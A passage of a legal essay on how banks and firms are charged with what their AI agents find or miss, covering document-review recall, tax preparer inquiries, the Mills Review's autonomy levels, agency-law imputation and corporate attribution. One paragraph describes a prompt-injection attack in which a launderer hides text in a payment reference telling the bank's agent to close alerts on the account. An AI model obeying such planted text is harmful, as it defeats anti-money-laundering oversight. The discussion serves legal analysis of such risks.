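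The 80% estimate is also very uncertain, because it depends on only three documents. If the lawyers had found two, estimated recall would have been about 86%, and with four it would have been 75%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the number of missed documents runs from about 370 to 5,250, so recall could be anywhere from 58% to 95%. A sample of 15,000 with 30 relevant documents would give the same estimate, but with a range of roughly 74% to 86%. A judge told that a search achieved 80% recall ought to ask how many documents people reviewed to estimate it.

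Recall also counts every document equally. A search can have excellent recall and still be nearly useless if it finds 7,200 routine invoices but misses the one email in which a director admits the fraud. The sample is of little use if the same AI model reads it, because the model may reject the same documents again.

In England, a High Court judge approved machine review in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB* (2016). The Civil Justice Council says the scope and quality of the search are still the main issues. It notes that newer AI tools work from detailed written instructions, so one party may want to see the other's instructions and how it tested them. People are needed to test and validate the tool, but not for the final search. The Council knew of no dispute about this that had needed a judge, and saw no pressing need for parties to declare which tools they used.

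A lawyer can miss 1,800 documents and still have made a reasonable inquiry, but can't file one false citation, partly because having people read 900,000 documents would be too expensive, while anyone can read 30 cases. Another reason is that a lawyer who signs a brief asserts that each cited case exists and supports the argument, whereas a lawyer who signs a document production asserts only that the search was reasonable. A 1% error rate would be excellent in a search of a million documents, but if 1% of a tool's citations were false, about a quarter of briefs with 30 citations would contain at least one false citation.

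### When a tax return looks wrong

Some duties of inquiry begin only when something looks odd. Paid tax preparers in the United States have one under Treasury Regulation 1.6695-2 when a return claims certain benefits, such as the earned income tax credit for people on low pay. They may generally rely on what their clients tell them, but they may not ignore its implications. They must make reasonable inquiries if a reasonable and well-informed preparer would conclude that the information appears to be incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete, and they must record the questions and answers at the time. The penalty for each failure is $500, adjusted for inflation.

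In one of the regulation's examples, a 22-year-old client who has never married says she has two sons, aged 10 and 11. She may be telling the truth, since she could have adopted them, but the preparer has to ask before entering the boys on the return.

Suppose a tax firm has an AI agent interview clients online. The agent could do this part of the job very well. It would compare the ages every time, even on the busiest evening of the season, and keep a complete record of the conversation. If the client said she had adopted the boys and the agent asked for the court papers, it would be hard to say that the inquiry was worse because software conducted it.

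If the agent doesn't ask, the preparer who signs the return has a weak defence in saying that she never saw the ages and had no reason to make inquiries. The test is what a reasonable preparer would have concluded from the information furnished, and the client gave those answers so that the firm could use them to prepare this return. In the mule-account case, the British prosecutor had to show that information on the bank's server had come to some particular employee, whereas here an identifiable person used the information to complete the return and signed it.

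A preparer can avoid the penalty by showing that the firm's normal procedures were reasonably designed to ensure compliance, that the firm routinely followed them, and that the failure was isolated and inadvertent. A firm could argue that its agent was such a procedure. The firm would need to have tested whether the agent notices impossible ages. As with wrongly closed alerts, it would also struggle to call a failure isolated if the agent had made the same mistake on 400 returns.

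### Reasonable steps by a senior manager

While a lawyer or tax preparer signs a particular document, the UK's Senior Managers Regime makes a named senior manager at a bank responsible for each important area of the business. When the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in that area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against the manager if it shows that they did not take the steps a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take. It can do so even if the manager did not know about the breach. The argument is mainly about what the manager did, though what they should have found out also matters, as it does for constructive knowledge.

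*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA on AI in retail financial services, considers how well this works as software takes over more decisions. It describes five levels of autonomy, based on what is left for the human to do. The examples in the table apply these levels to a bank's alerts.

| Level | Human's role | Example with an alert | Mills on the Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
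| 1 | Operator | AI summarises the account and an analyst investigates | Works well |
| 2 | Collaborator | The analyst and the AI investigate together | Works well |
| 3 | Consultant | AI recommends closing the alert and the analyst decides | Works well, but people may need to challenge the AI effectively |
| 4 | Approver | AI prepares the closure and the analyst authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
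| 5 | Observer | AI closes alerts within set limits and the analyst monitors results | Under pressure, because control is hard to demonstrate |

The agent that closed the alert on the mule account was working at level 5. Mills thinks that a named manager is still clearly responsible at that level, but may struggle to exercise any meaningful control, and that the FCA may find it difficult to work out afterwards who in practice made the decision. Models that change over time make this worse, since the agent a manager approved in January may behave differently by June.

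A bank is not obviously safer at level 4. An analyst who has to authorise 400 closures in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and would sign every file with very little judgment. Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. A manager might learn much more about the agent's mistakes by letting it close alerts by itself and having two analysts spend the whole day reviewing a carefully chosen sample.

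The existing rules on delegation by senior managers are written for delegation to people. A senior manager must take reasonable steps to delegate only to "an appropriate person" and must oversee that person effectively. An AI agent is not a person, so on a literal reading a manager can't delegate to it. On the more natural reading, software is part of the firm's systems, and the manager is responsible for choosing, testing and supervising it. On either reading, a manager couldn't defend a breach by saying that the agent made the decision.

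The firms that responded to the review did not want the regime changed, but they wanted to know what counts as reasonable steps, which CMS's *The Mills Review* calls an open question. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reported that the regime would stay as it is and that a publication on good and poor practice was due later in 2026. Mills is hopeful that future models will be less opaque, and that better tools for testing them before and after deployment will help managers show that they acted reasonably.

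Managers could partly follow the model of legal document review by checking a sample of the alerts the agent closed, using it to estimate how many launderers the agent misses, and stating how uncertain that estimate is. But a lawyer can normally tell whether an email is relevant by reading it, while a bank often never learns whether a customer was a criminal. The estimate would therefore leave out launderers who also fool the bank's analysts.

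### Why the person who signs still answers

Software can carry out an inquiry because we judge an inquiry by the steps taken. A court can find out which records an agent searched, what it asked and how often it misses things, without deciding whether it understood the records. Software may well do better than a person in some kinds of inquiry. Judge Peck had good reason to refuse to hold document-review software to a higher standard than the lawyers it replaced.

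Software that can carry out a reasonable inquiry may still be unable to answer for the result. A judge who reads a brief, or a tax authority that pays a credit, will not repeat the inquiry and needs someone who has a reason to do it properly. The threat of a fine or the loss of a licence gives a lawyer that reason. A penalty does not deter an AI agent, and the company that sells the agent has made no promise to the court. The person who signs can also decide whether to use the agent for the task and how much of its work to check.

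Liability may be somewhat unfair to a signer who had no say in which system the firm bought, especially a junior analyst with 400 files to approve. But this is mostly a reason to make the firm liable as well, as American rule-makers did four years after *Pavelic*. If only the signer were liable, a firm could give its staff an unreliable agent and too little time to check it, and leave them to bear the consequences.

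So if the law required the bank to look into the mule account, the agent's work at 02:00 could count as the bank's inquiry, even though no employee was awake. Whether that inquiry was reasonable would depend partly on what the bank had done beforehand to test the agent, and partly on the file itself. If, according to the log, the agent closed the alert without finding an explanation for the pattern, the inquiry was inadequate, as it would have been if a human had done the same.

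## Attributing what an AI agent perceived to the person using it

If a human reviewer had written the note about the mule account, an American court could have treated the bank as knowing what she knew, even if she had told nobody. Lawyers call this imputation. The principal (here, the bank) bears the legal consequences of knowing what its agent (the reviewer) knew. "Agent" here means a legal agent, not software.

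### How a principal comes to know what an agent knows

The main American version of the rule is section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 2006. A restatement is not legislation, but judges often follow it. When a court is deciding a principal's legal relations with a third party, it imputes a fact to the principal under section 5.03 if these conditions hold:

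1. The agent knows the fact or has reason to know it.
2. Knowledge of the fact is material to the agent's duties to the principal.
3. The agent does not owe anyone else a duty to keep the fact from the principal.
4. The agent is not acting against the principal, in a narrow sense that section 5.04 defines.

*When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003), by the law professor in charge of drafting this Restatement, gives the example of an art collector who hires an agent to buy land for a museum. Before the sale is complete, the agent learns that somebody has an unrecorded lien on the land, a claim on it as security for a debt. He doesn't tell the collector because he will lose his commission if she backs out. She takes the land subject to the lien, as if she had known about it herself.

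"Reason to know" covers what a reasonable person would infer from the facts the agent does know. In another of DeMott's examples, an estate agent notices small piles of sawdust around a building and knows that termites leave them, but doesn't investigate because she doesn't want to delay the sale. She has reason to know about the termites, and so does the owner she represents. If she had never visited the building, there would be nothing to impute, and the owner would be liable only if he had a duty to inspect it and had left the inspection to her. The rule in Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal* (2020), part of a collection of principles of international business law, is broader and covers anything the agent ought to have known.

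The law attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal, but not the principal's knowledge to the agent. If the collector knew that her Vermeer was a forgery and let an unknowing agent sell it as genuine, her knowledge alone would not make the agent liable for fraud. The collector could still be liable, because she had used an innocent person to mislead the buyer. A company that hid what it knew from its AI agent could hardly be in a better position than the collector.

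### Why judges impute knowledge

Imputation has two traditional explanations. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought agency law treated principal and agent as one person. Joseph Story thought agents have a duty to pass on what they learn, so a court may presume they did.

DeMott finds both explanations incomplete. If principal and agent were one person, the principal's knowledge should also pass down to the agent. Story's presumption does not explain why courts impute knowledge even when the principal told the agent to say nothing or can prove that the agent said nothing.

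DeMott's own explanation is that principals choose, instruct and pay their agents, which gives them a lot of influence over what their agents tell them. An agent on commission has a reason to hide bad news, and a principal who would rather not hear it can make that clear without leaving evidence. Without imputation, the principal could keep the profits if the buyer of a forgery never found out, and plead ignorance if he did. Imputation removes that advantage, giving principals a reason to supervise their agents and set up systems for reporting bad news. DeMott thinks this reasoning is at least as strong for organisations, which could otherwise leave awkward facts with employees who have nothing to do with the transaction.

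The rule can be harsh because it treats a principal as knowing what the agent knew, even if the principal chose and supervised the agent perfectly. DeMott accepts this, partly because a rule that depended on the principal's fault would be harder to apply.

### Why an AI agent falls outside the rule

Section 5.03 does not apply directly to software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. In a comment on section 1.04, the drafters wrote that computer programs cannot be principals or agents and are instruments of the people who use them.

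Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, points out that the drafters limited this to programs "at present". He thinks they had simple automated tools in mind and argues that courts should now recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, disagree because software can't consent to a relationship and isn't afraid of being sued. They would instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve.

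According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability typically argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. A company that uses software could make the first argument in every case. If it succeeded, a bank that replaced 40 reviewers with an AI agent would, strangely, be treated as knowing much less about its customers, even though the agent read the same files and wrote the same notes.

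Judges could avoid this result by applying section 5.03 to software by analogy, or by treating what the software recorded as information its user has.

### Imputation by analogy

DeMott's reasons for imputation apply well to AI agents. A bank that doesn't want bad news from a human reviewer has to hint that she shouldn't report it and hope she complies. With an AI agent, the bank can decide that nobody receives its notes. Desai and Riedl observe that engineers can require software to inform its user, and that software has much less room to disobey than a human agent does. So when an AI agent's findings reach nobody, it is usually because of a choice someone made when setting it up.

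In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that incentives and monitoring may not work well on AI agents because of their speed and scale and because people can't interpret their decisions. This gives us reason to doubt that a bank can control its agent perfectly. But imputation gives an incentive to the bank rather than to the software, and the bank can respond by testing the agent, changing who receives its notes or using it for fewer tasks.

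A court that used the analogy would have to decide what the agent "knew", a word that is hard to apply to software. "Reason to know" makes this easier because the court would not have to decide whether the agent had inferred anything. It could establish from the logs which transfers the agent had read, and then consider what a reasonable person would have inferred from them.

A language model also learned most of what it knows before the bank started using it. English and American courts have disagreed about whether to impute knowledge that an agent gained outside its work for the principal. In the English case *Société Générale v Tramways Union* (1884), a company's secretary learned at a relative's funeral that somebody had a claim on shares in the company. The court refused to impute this knowledge to the company because he had not attended the funeral on its behalf. DeMott says that most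 American courts consider only whether the fact is material to the agent's duties. However, *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) describes the American doctrine as covering knowledge that the agent acquired in the course of the agency relationship.

Suppose a bank uses a model whose training data included a local newspaper report about a customer's fraud conviction. On the broader American approach, the bank might count as knowing about the conviction. DeMott argues that principals often choose agents for what the agents already know, and a bank buys a model partly for its general knowledge of crime. But it would be unreasonable to treat the bank as knowing every fact about every customer that the model might produce if prompted in the right way.

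American courts do not impute a fact that the agent once knew but had forgotten by the time it acted for the principal. This rule suggests a sensible limit for AI agents. The closest equivalent for a model is a fact from its training that it did not retrieve while working on the file. Under that limit, a court would impute knowledge of the conviction to the bank if the agent mentioned it in its note, but not otherwise.

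A bank has less of an excuse for forgetting what its AI agent wrote down. An agent that starts each review afresh won't remember in June the warning it wrote in March, but the warning is still on the bank's server. If the agent can't see it, the bank didn't give it access. Some American courts presume that a human agent still remembers what he learned recently, because claiming to have forgotten bad news is so convenient. Using an agent that can't remember is at least as convenient for a bank.

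### When the agent acts against its principal

The adverse-interest exception in section 5.04 protects a principal whose agent has turned against it. In DeMott's land example, the court charges the collector with knowledge of the lien if her agent kept quiet to protect his commission, but not if the seller bribed him to keep quiet. The cases differ because she had agreed to the commission but had nothing to do with the bribe.

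The adverse interest exception is narrow. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, limits it to an agent who acted solely for his own purposes or those of a third party. According to the accompanying comment, the agent must generally have abandoned the principal's interests completely. Even then, the jury may find the principal liable if the plaintiff dealt with the agent in good faith, the principal knowingly received a benefit, or the agent was the principal's sole representative.

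An AI agent that closes too many alerts because the bank tuned it to work quickly is like the agent on commission. It behaves badly because of incentives or instructions its principal chose, so the exception should not apply.

The nearest equivalent to the bribe is an attack by the customer. A launderer might hide text in a payment reference that instructs the agent to close any alert about the account. If the agent obeys, an outsider caused its failure to report, which helps the bank's case. But the comparison is imperfect because the agent was fooled rather than disloyal, and a human reviewer who believes a customer's lie is still working for the bank. The bank's case would be weaker still if this kind of attack was well known in the industry and the bank had done nothing to prevent it.

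### Treating the agent's records as the user's own

A judge who thinks the analogy goes too far could start from the Restatement's description of software as an instrument. Seng and Tan defend this view and borrow the Restatement's example of a man who trains his dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays later. The dog is not the man's agent, but he owes the shop for the beer because he used the dog to buy it.

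But if the dog sees a burglary on the way home, its owner doesn't know about it. An AI agent differs from the dog because it leaves a written record in its user's files. The bank could find the note about the mule account by searching for the customer's name, so it is fairly reasonable to say that the bank has the information.

Courts and legislators already treat people as having received messages they never read. DeMott explains that American courts distinguish what an agent happens to know from a notification, a notice that a third party gives in order to affect legal rights. A notification to an agent with authority to receive it is effective whether or not the agent passes it on. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, a person receives an electronic message when it enters the system they have designated for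 such messages, in a form the system can process. No individual needs to be aware of it. If another bank sent a fraud warning to the designated address at 02:00, the bank would have received it at 02:00.

The agent's note did not come from a third party, so these rules do not cover it. But it would be odd if an outsider's unread email had more effect on the bank than a note from the software the bank chose to review its customers.

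Having a document is different from knowing what it says. Seng and Tan discuss a Pennsylvania case from the 1940s, *Bernstein v. Northwestern National Bank*, where a customer put a bag in a bank's night depository. The court accepted that the bank had custody of the bag, but held that the bank did not owe the customer the money as a debt until it had taken some further step. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court later held that a night deposit could create a debt. The agent's note is much like the bag in the earlier case, because the bank had the note at 02:00 but nobody had read it.

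Attribution also risks treating the bank as knowing everything that anyone could work out from its records. A court could limit attribution to facts that the agent actually identified in a task to which they were material, which is close to the test in section 5.03.

So treating records as the user's own helps most under an objective test, where the court must establish what information the bank had, but it does not show that anyone suspected anything.

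### Whose mind counts in an English company

English judges have mostly approached the problem by identifying which people count as the company. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) contrasts this search for a company's "directing mind and will" with the broader idea of collective knowledge, which combines facts that different people know.

The leading case is *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop had run out of washing powder at the reduced price advertised in its window. An assistant put out packets at the full price, and the shop's manager failed to notice. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper precautions and another person was to blame. The House of Lords held that the manager was "another person" because he was not part of the company's directing mind, meaning the board and perhaps some very senior people to whom it had delegated its powers. This makes it much harder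 to convict a large company, whose directors rarely deal with customers, than a small one whose owner works behind the counter. An AI agent reviewing alerts is further from the board than a shop manager is.

Lord Hoffmann took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), which the Privy Council heard on appeal from New Zealand. Meridian's chief investment officer and a colleague had used funds the company managed to buy a large stake in a listed company without telling Meridian's board. A statute required anyone with such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they had it. Lord Hoffmann held that a court should interpret the particular rule to decide whose knowledge the legislature meant to count as the company's. This statute was meant to make investors disclose their stakes quickly. If only the board's knowledge counted,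 a board could delay disclosure by paying no attention to what its investment managers were buying. He therefore treated the investment officer's knowledge as Meridian's.

This is probably the best English argument for attributing an AI agent's findings to the company that uses it. A duty to report money laundering also exists to get information to the authorities quickly, and a bank could defeat that purpose by leaving its software's findings unread. The judge in the *Shah* trial answered a similar question when he decided that HSBC's suspicion was that of its nominated officer.

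But Lord Hoffmann was choosing which person's knowledge to count, and the investment officer knew what he had bought. To reach the same result for software, a judge would have to conclude that Parliament meant to count a finding that no person knew about. This might be possible under a statute that covers what a company "ought to know", but it is much harder under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act, where most of the wording suggests that Parliament was thinking of employees.

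Parliament has since made it easier to convict companies. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, an organisation is guilty of a listed economic crime if one of its senior managers commits the crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The prosecutor no longer has to show that the manager was the directing mind. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the rule from economic crimes to criminal offences generally.

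The 2026 Act widened the range of offences that can be attributed to a company, but a senior manager must still have committed the offence, including its mental element. If the head of a bank's financial crime department reads the agent's note, suspects the customer and does nothing, she may be guilty of failing to report, and the bank can be guilty with her. If the agent now reads about customers in her place, she suspects nobody, and the new rule does not make the bank liable. The reform is therefore least useful against companies that have automated the most of this work.

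All the English routes to attribution start from a human being who had the relevant state of mind, so none of them works when no human being had it. They differ in how senior that person must be.

### Contracts that no human read

Contract law has had less trouble with machines. In 1933, an American court held that a coin-operated gas meter could sell gas with nobody from the gas company present. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), State Farm's computer reinstated a lapsed car insurance policy, with cover reaching back to before an accident. State Farm said this was the computer's mistake, but a federal appeal court held the company to the policy. The court reasoned that errors by State Farm's staff had caused the reinstatement, and that it made no difference that an "unimaginative mechanical device" had processed it.

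*Bockhorst* is a good precedent for the rule that a company can't blame its computer, but a weaker one for the rule that a company knows whatever its computer has detected. The judges attributed the computer's output to human mistakes they could identify, and did not have to consider a fact that only the computer had detected.

The statutes on electronic contracts have the same limit. Under UETA, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what the terms were. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person concerned. In UETA's official comments, which Seng and Tan quote, the drafters called an electronic agent a tool and explained that the intention to make a contract comes from the programming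 and use of the machine. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

A person who intends in advance to be bound does not yet know what the machine will find, so the judges in *Quoine* had to examine the programmer's knowledge separately.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can use as a basis for their own legislation. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the Model Law attributes an action by an automated system to the person who uses the system for that purpose. This rule applies to actions, so it doesn't treat what a system detected as its user's knowledge.

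Under the Model Law's provision on unexpected actions, a party may not rely on something the other side's system did if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew or should have known that. Suppose a retailer's agent offers a £900 laptop for £9. A buyer who sees the price and realises it is a mistake can't hold the retailer to it. If an AI agent buys the laptop while its owner is asleep, a court has to decide what the owner should have known about an offer they never saw. The court could consider how the owner had set up the agent, but would still need a way to attribute the agent's information to the owner.

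### Statutes that stop a company blaming its AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still raise other defences, including that the AI did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

A defendant in California can't defend itself by saying that its AI agent acted on its own, but the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. Suppose a pensioner there loses $40,000 to a fraudster whose account a bank's AI agent had flagged and then cleared. If she sues the bank for negligence, the dispute will be about how the bank tested and supervised the agent.

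If the pensioner sues the bank for aiding the fraud, she has to prove more. A California appeal court held in *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005) that a bank is liable for aiding and abetting only if it actually knew of the specific wrong it was helping to commit. The bank can deny that it had this knowledge by replying that none of its employees knew about the fraudster, and AB 316 doesn't forbid that reply. She would need the judge to impute the agent's finding to the bank, by analogy or otherwise.

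In its guide *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to focus on the human or company that deployed the AI system. That is very likely right about who pays, but the pensioner's lawyer must still prove what the bank knew.

### One supplier's agent at several banks

Many banks will not build their own agents. Suppose a supplier runs the same AI agent for three banks, and a criminal has an account at each. In one week, each account receives 20 payments of £150 and sends the £3,000 to the same company abroad. This may look unremarkable to each bank alone, but anyone who could see all three accounts would find that 60 payments had come in and the full £9,000 had gone to one company.

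Much depends on how the supplier has set up the system. If each bank's data is completely separate, the agents at the three banks share only their training, like analysts who took the same course, and there is no good reason to charge one bank with what another bank's agent found. American courts tend to disregard where human agents learned a fact, partly because, as DeMott puts it, quoting the previous Restatement, an agent's mind "cannot be divided into compartments". But a supplier can divide a software system, and has strong commercial and legal reasons to do so.

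If the agent can see all three accounts, it has the whole pattern while working for each bank. But section 5.03 excludes from imputation any facts that an agent has a duty to keep from the principal. DeMott gives the example of a court that refused to impute a company doctor's confidential knowledge of employees' health to their employer. The Restatement also forbids agents to use one principal's confidential information for anyone else's benefit. If the supplier has promised each bank confidentiality, a court applying these rules by analogy would not impute the combined pattern to any of the banks.

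Confidentiality is a less convincing answer if the banks could have waived it. British and American legislation allows banks to share information about suspected financial crime in some circumstances, so the three banks could authorise the supplier to warn each of them. If they had hired it jointly to look for criminals who use several banks, they might resemble what the Restatement calls coprincipals, who appoint one agent to act for all of them in the same matter. It would then be hard for them to argue that the supplier should have kept the pattern secret. Banks that had each bought the same product separately would not be coprincipals.

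The supplier may also have knowledge as a company because, unlike its software, it is a legal person. It can be a bank's legal agent if it has agreed to act on the bank's behalf and under its control. If one of its employees read the note about the mule account at 02:00, an American court could, without reasoning by analogy, impute her knowledge to the supplier and then, if the other conditions hold, to the bank. A bank that outsources its reviews to a firm with human staff might therefore know more, in law, than a bank that runs the same agent itself with no human staff reviewing its work.

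Suppliers' contracts usually describe them as independent service providers, and a bank would rely on that to deny that the supplier was its agent. A court would look at how much control the bank actually had, but many suppliers decide for themselves how their systems work. Even so, a bank with a duty to review its customers would keep that duty after outsourcing the review, just as DeMott's landowner was responsible if he left a required inspection to an estate agent who never turned up.

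### What the mule account's bank knew

The conditions in section 5.03 fit the American version of the mule-account case quite well. The transfers were material to the agent's task, which was solely to review them. The agent had processed them, and they gave a reasonable person at least some reason to infer that the customer was moving criminal money. Nobody had attacked the agent, and it had no duty to hide anything from the bank.

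The bank owes the reporting duty to the government rather than to somebody who did business with it, but that isn't a serious obstacle, because the government can benefit from imputation too. DeMott cites a case in which a federal appeal court relied on imputation against a company over a tax on diesel fuel. The remaining obstacle is that the reviewer was a program. An American prosecutor or regulator could usually avoid this by relying on the bank's "reason to suspect", which the transfers in its own records may be enough to establish.

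The pensioner in California needs imputation more because she must prove actual knowledge. The agent knew about the transfers and had reason to think they were criminal. If a judge imputed exactly that to the bank, the bank would have reason to know about the fraud but would still lack actual knowledge of it. Her case would be stronger if the agent had written, with evidence to support it, that the customer was certainly a fraudster.

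In England, attribution adds very little to the prosecutor's case at 02:00. Under *Tesco* and the senior-manager rule, the prosecutor has no human being to identify. Under *Meridian*, the prosecutor could argue that Parliament meant the bank's monitoring system to count, but the wording of section 330 weighs against that argument.

If an AI agent read the note, a British bank would have a better answer to the prosecutor than if it had paid a person to read it. That could change if a senior manager opened the file in the morning and suspected the customer.

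## Combining knowledge spread across employees and systems

Imputation lets a court treat a company as knowing what one of its agents knew, but it doesn't help when no single agent knew enough. In a large bank, one department may know what a customer earns, another how much money passes through a company's account, and a third which phone logs in to both the customer's and the company's accounts. Aggregation treats the bank as knowing all these facts together. American judges disagree about when to allow it, and English judges have refused to use it to establish dishonesty. AI agents make the issue harder to avoid, because one agent can read every department's files.

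### The customer with several cheques

In the 1980s, American banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough handed a teller at a branch of the Bank of New England between two and four cheques at once. Each was for less than $10,000, but together they came to more, and the teller gave him the cash in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

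A jury convicted the Bank of New England on 31 counts of wilfully failing to report cash transactions over $10,000, which was a felony when the failures were part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. The bank appealed to the First Circuit in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), arguing that the rules did not clearly cover withdrawals made with several small cheques. The judges disagreed, because the regulations defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash and the customer, McDonough, had received more than $10,000 each time.

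The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this let the jury convict it for poor internal communications. The First Circuit replied that corporations divide knowledge as they divide work, and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary".

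The instruction was narrower than the case's reputation suggests. Its example combined employees' knowledge of the reporting rules, not clues about a customer. The prosecutor had to prove wilfulness separately, by showing either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations.

There was plenty of evidence of wilfulness. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed no report because McDonough was "a good customer". A memo in May 1983 had told branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. Employees speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected him of arranging his withdrawals to avoid reports. On 7 August 1984, the branch manager and a head teller learned that the withdrawals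 were reportable. The bank still had time to report the 31 July withdrawal but didn't.

The jury could therefore probably have convicted the bank without adding one employee's knowledge to another's. Yet McDonough and the two head tellers were cleared of all charges, and only the bank was convicted. A prosecutor who can rely on the organisation's knowledge and indifference does not have to prove which individual was to blame.

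### When the sum is the guilty state of mind

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive materials. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest but was also working for companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, and a jury found that SAIC had knowingly made 60 false claims for payment and 17 false statements. The judgment was about $6.5 million.

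In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial of the False Claims Act counts because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury on corporate knowledge. The judge had told jurors to treat everything the employees of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) knew as one "collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. Under this instruction, an honest failure of communication could make SAIC liable for fraud and triple damages, even if no individual had known about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts.

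The judges gave two reasons for not following the First Circuit. The first was that guilt in the earlier case had depended on the wrongful intent of specific employees. This is not quite accurate, since that jury could also convict for organisational indifference, but indifference is still a fault beyond having scattered information. The second and better reason was that the False Claims Act already covers companies that divide up knowledge to avoid liability. If a company's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff may be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. A contractor that keeps its AI agent away from the relevant files could therefore be liable because of its motive, without a court having to combine what different employees and systems knew.

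Gibson Dunn (2011) connected the SAIC decision to securities class actions, in which investors have similar difficulties. In *Tellabs* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that investors alleging fraud must plead facts that make guilty intent at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. When the case returned to the Seventh Circuit, the court rejected combining different employees' knowledge to show intent, but said investors could sometimes show it without naming the guilty person. For example, if General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, somebody senior enough to know the truth must have approved the announcement.

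The court in that example infers that a guilty person exists, rather than combining what innocent employees knew to find guilt. The inference is weaker if software writes and publishes the announcement, because it is possible that nobody senior saw it.

### Two honest men and a bungalow

English judges considered the same problem in a dispute over a bungalow on clay soil. According to isurv's *Armstrong v Strain*, the bungalow had been underpinned (had its foundations strengthened) five times. The owner, Strain, did not tell his estate agents. One of them, Skinner, told the buyers that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. They bought it for £2,400, and cracks soon appeared. Strain knew facts that made the statement false but did not know Skinner was making it, and Skinner did not know those facts.

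In *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), the buyers argued that a principal and an agent are one person in law, so Strain and his agent Skinner had committed fraud between them. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. According to the law report's summary, there is "no way of combining an innocent principal and agent" to produce dishonesty. The result would have been different if Strain had kept Skinner ignorant in the hope that he would mislead a buyer. The trial judge had acquitted Strain of that, but "with reservations".

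In *Armstrong v Strain*, the trial judge, Mr Justice Devlin, distinguished a man who is fully conscious of a fact from one who heard it once and "pigeon-holed it somewhere in his brain". Devlin held that deceit requires conscious knowledge.

Almost everything in a company's databases is at best pigeon-holed in this sense. An AI agent can retrieve it much faster than a clerk, but that retrieval doesn't make any human conscious of it. Under Devlin's test, a company would not commit deceit merely because its AI agent could have found a document contradicting a salesman's honest statement.

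### Why facts add up better than guilt

If one employee knows that a train leaves at nine and another knows that the journey takes two hours, we can fairly naturally say that their company has the information that the train arrives at eleven. Dishonesty doesn't combine in this way, because a dishonest statement conflicts with what the speaker believes. If Strain and Skinner each said only what he believed, combining their beliefs does not create a conflict in either man's mind. The D.C. Circuit relied on a similar principle from an earlier case, that several employees' careless acts cannot add up to a wrongful corporate intent.

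Whether it is reasonable to combine facts from different employees and systems also depends on the duty. A bank's combined records can give it "reason to suspect" a customer, but combining the knowledge of three employees who each suspected nothing does not amount to actual suspicion.

As the chess example showed, someone can have all the facts needed to work out an answer without knowing the answer. A court that wants to combine facts therefore needs a way to decide which ones the company should have connected.

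### What a German company should have looked up

Germany's Federal Court of Justice set out such a method in 1996, in a dispute over a land sale. A company counts as knowing a stored fact if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. When the company learned the fact, was it likely enough to matter later that a well-organised company would have recorded it?
2. Was it important enough that the company should still have had the record at the time of the later transaction?
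3. Did the company then have a reason, and a realistic opportunity, to look it up?

The court wanted people who deal with an organisation to be no worse off than people who deal with an individual. An individual seller who learned of a defect last year would normally remember it, whereas a company's employees in one office could know of the defect while those in another made the sale. But the court also warned against attributing so much knowledge to a company that its burden would far exceed any human ability.

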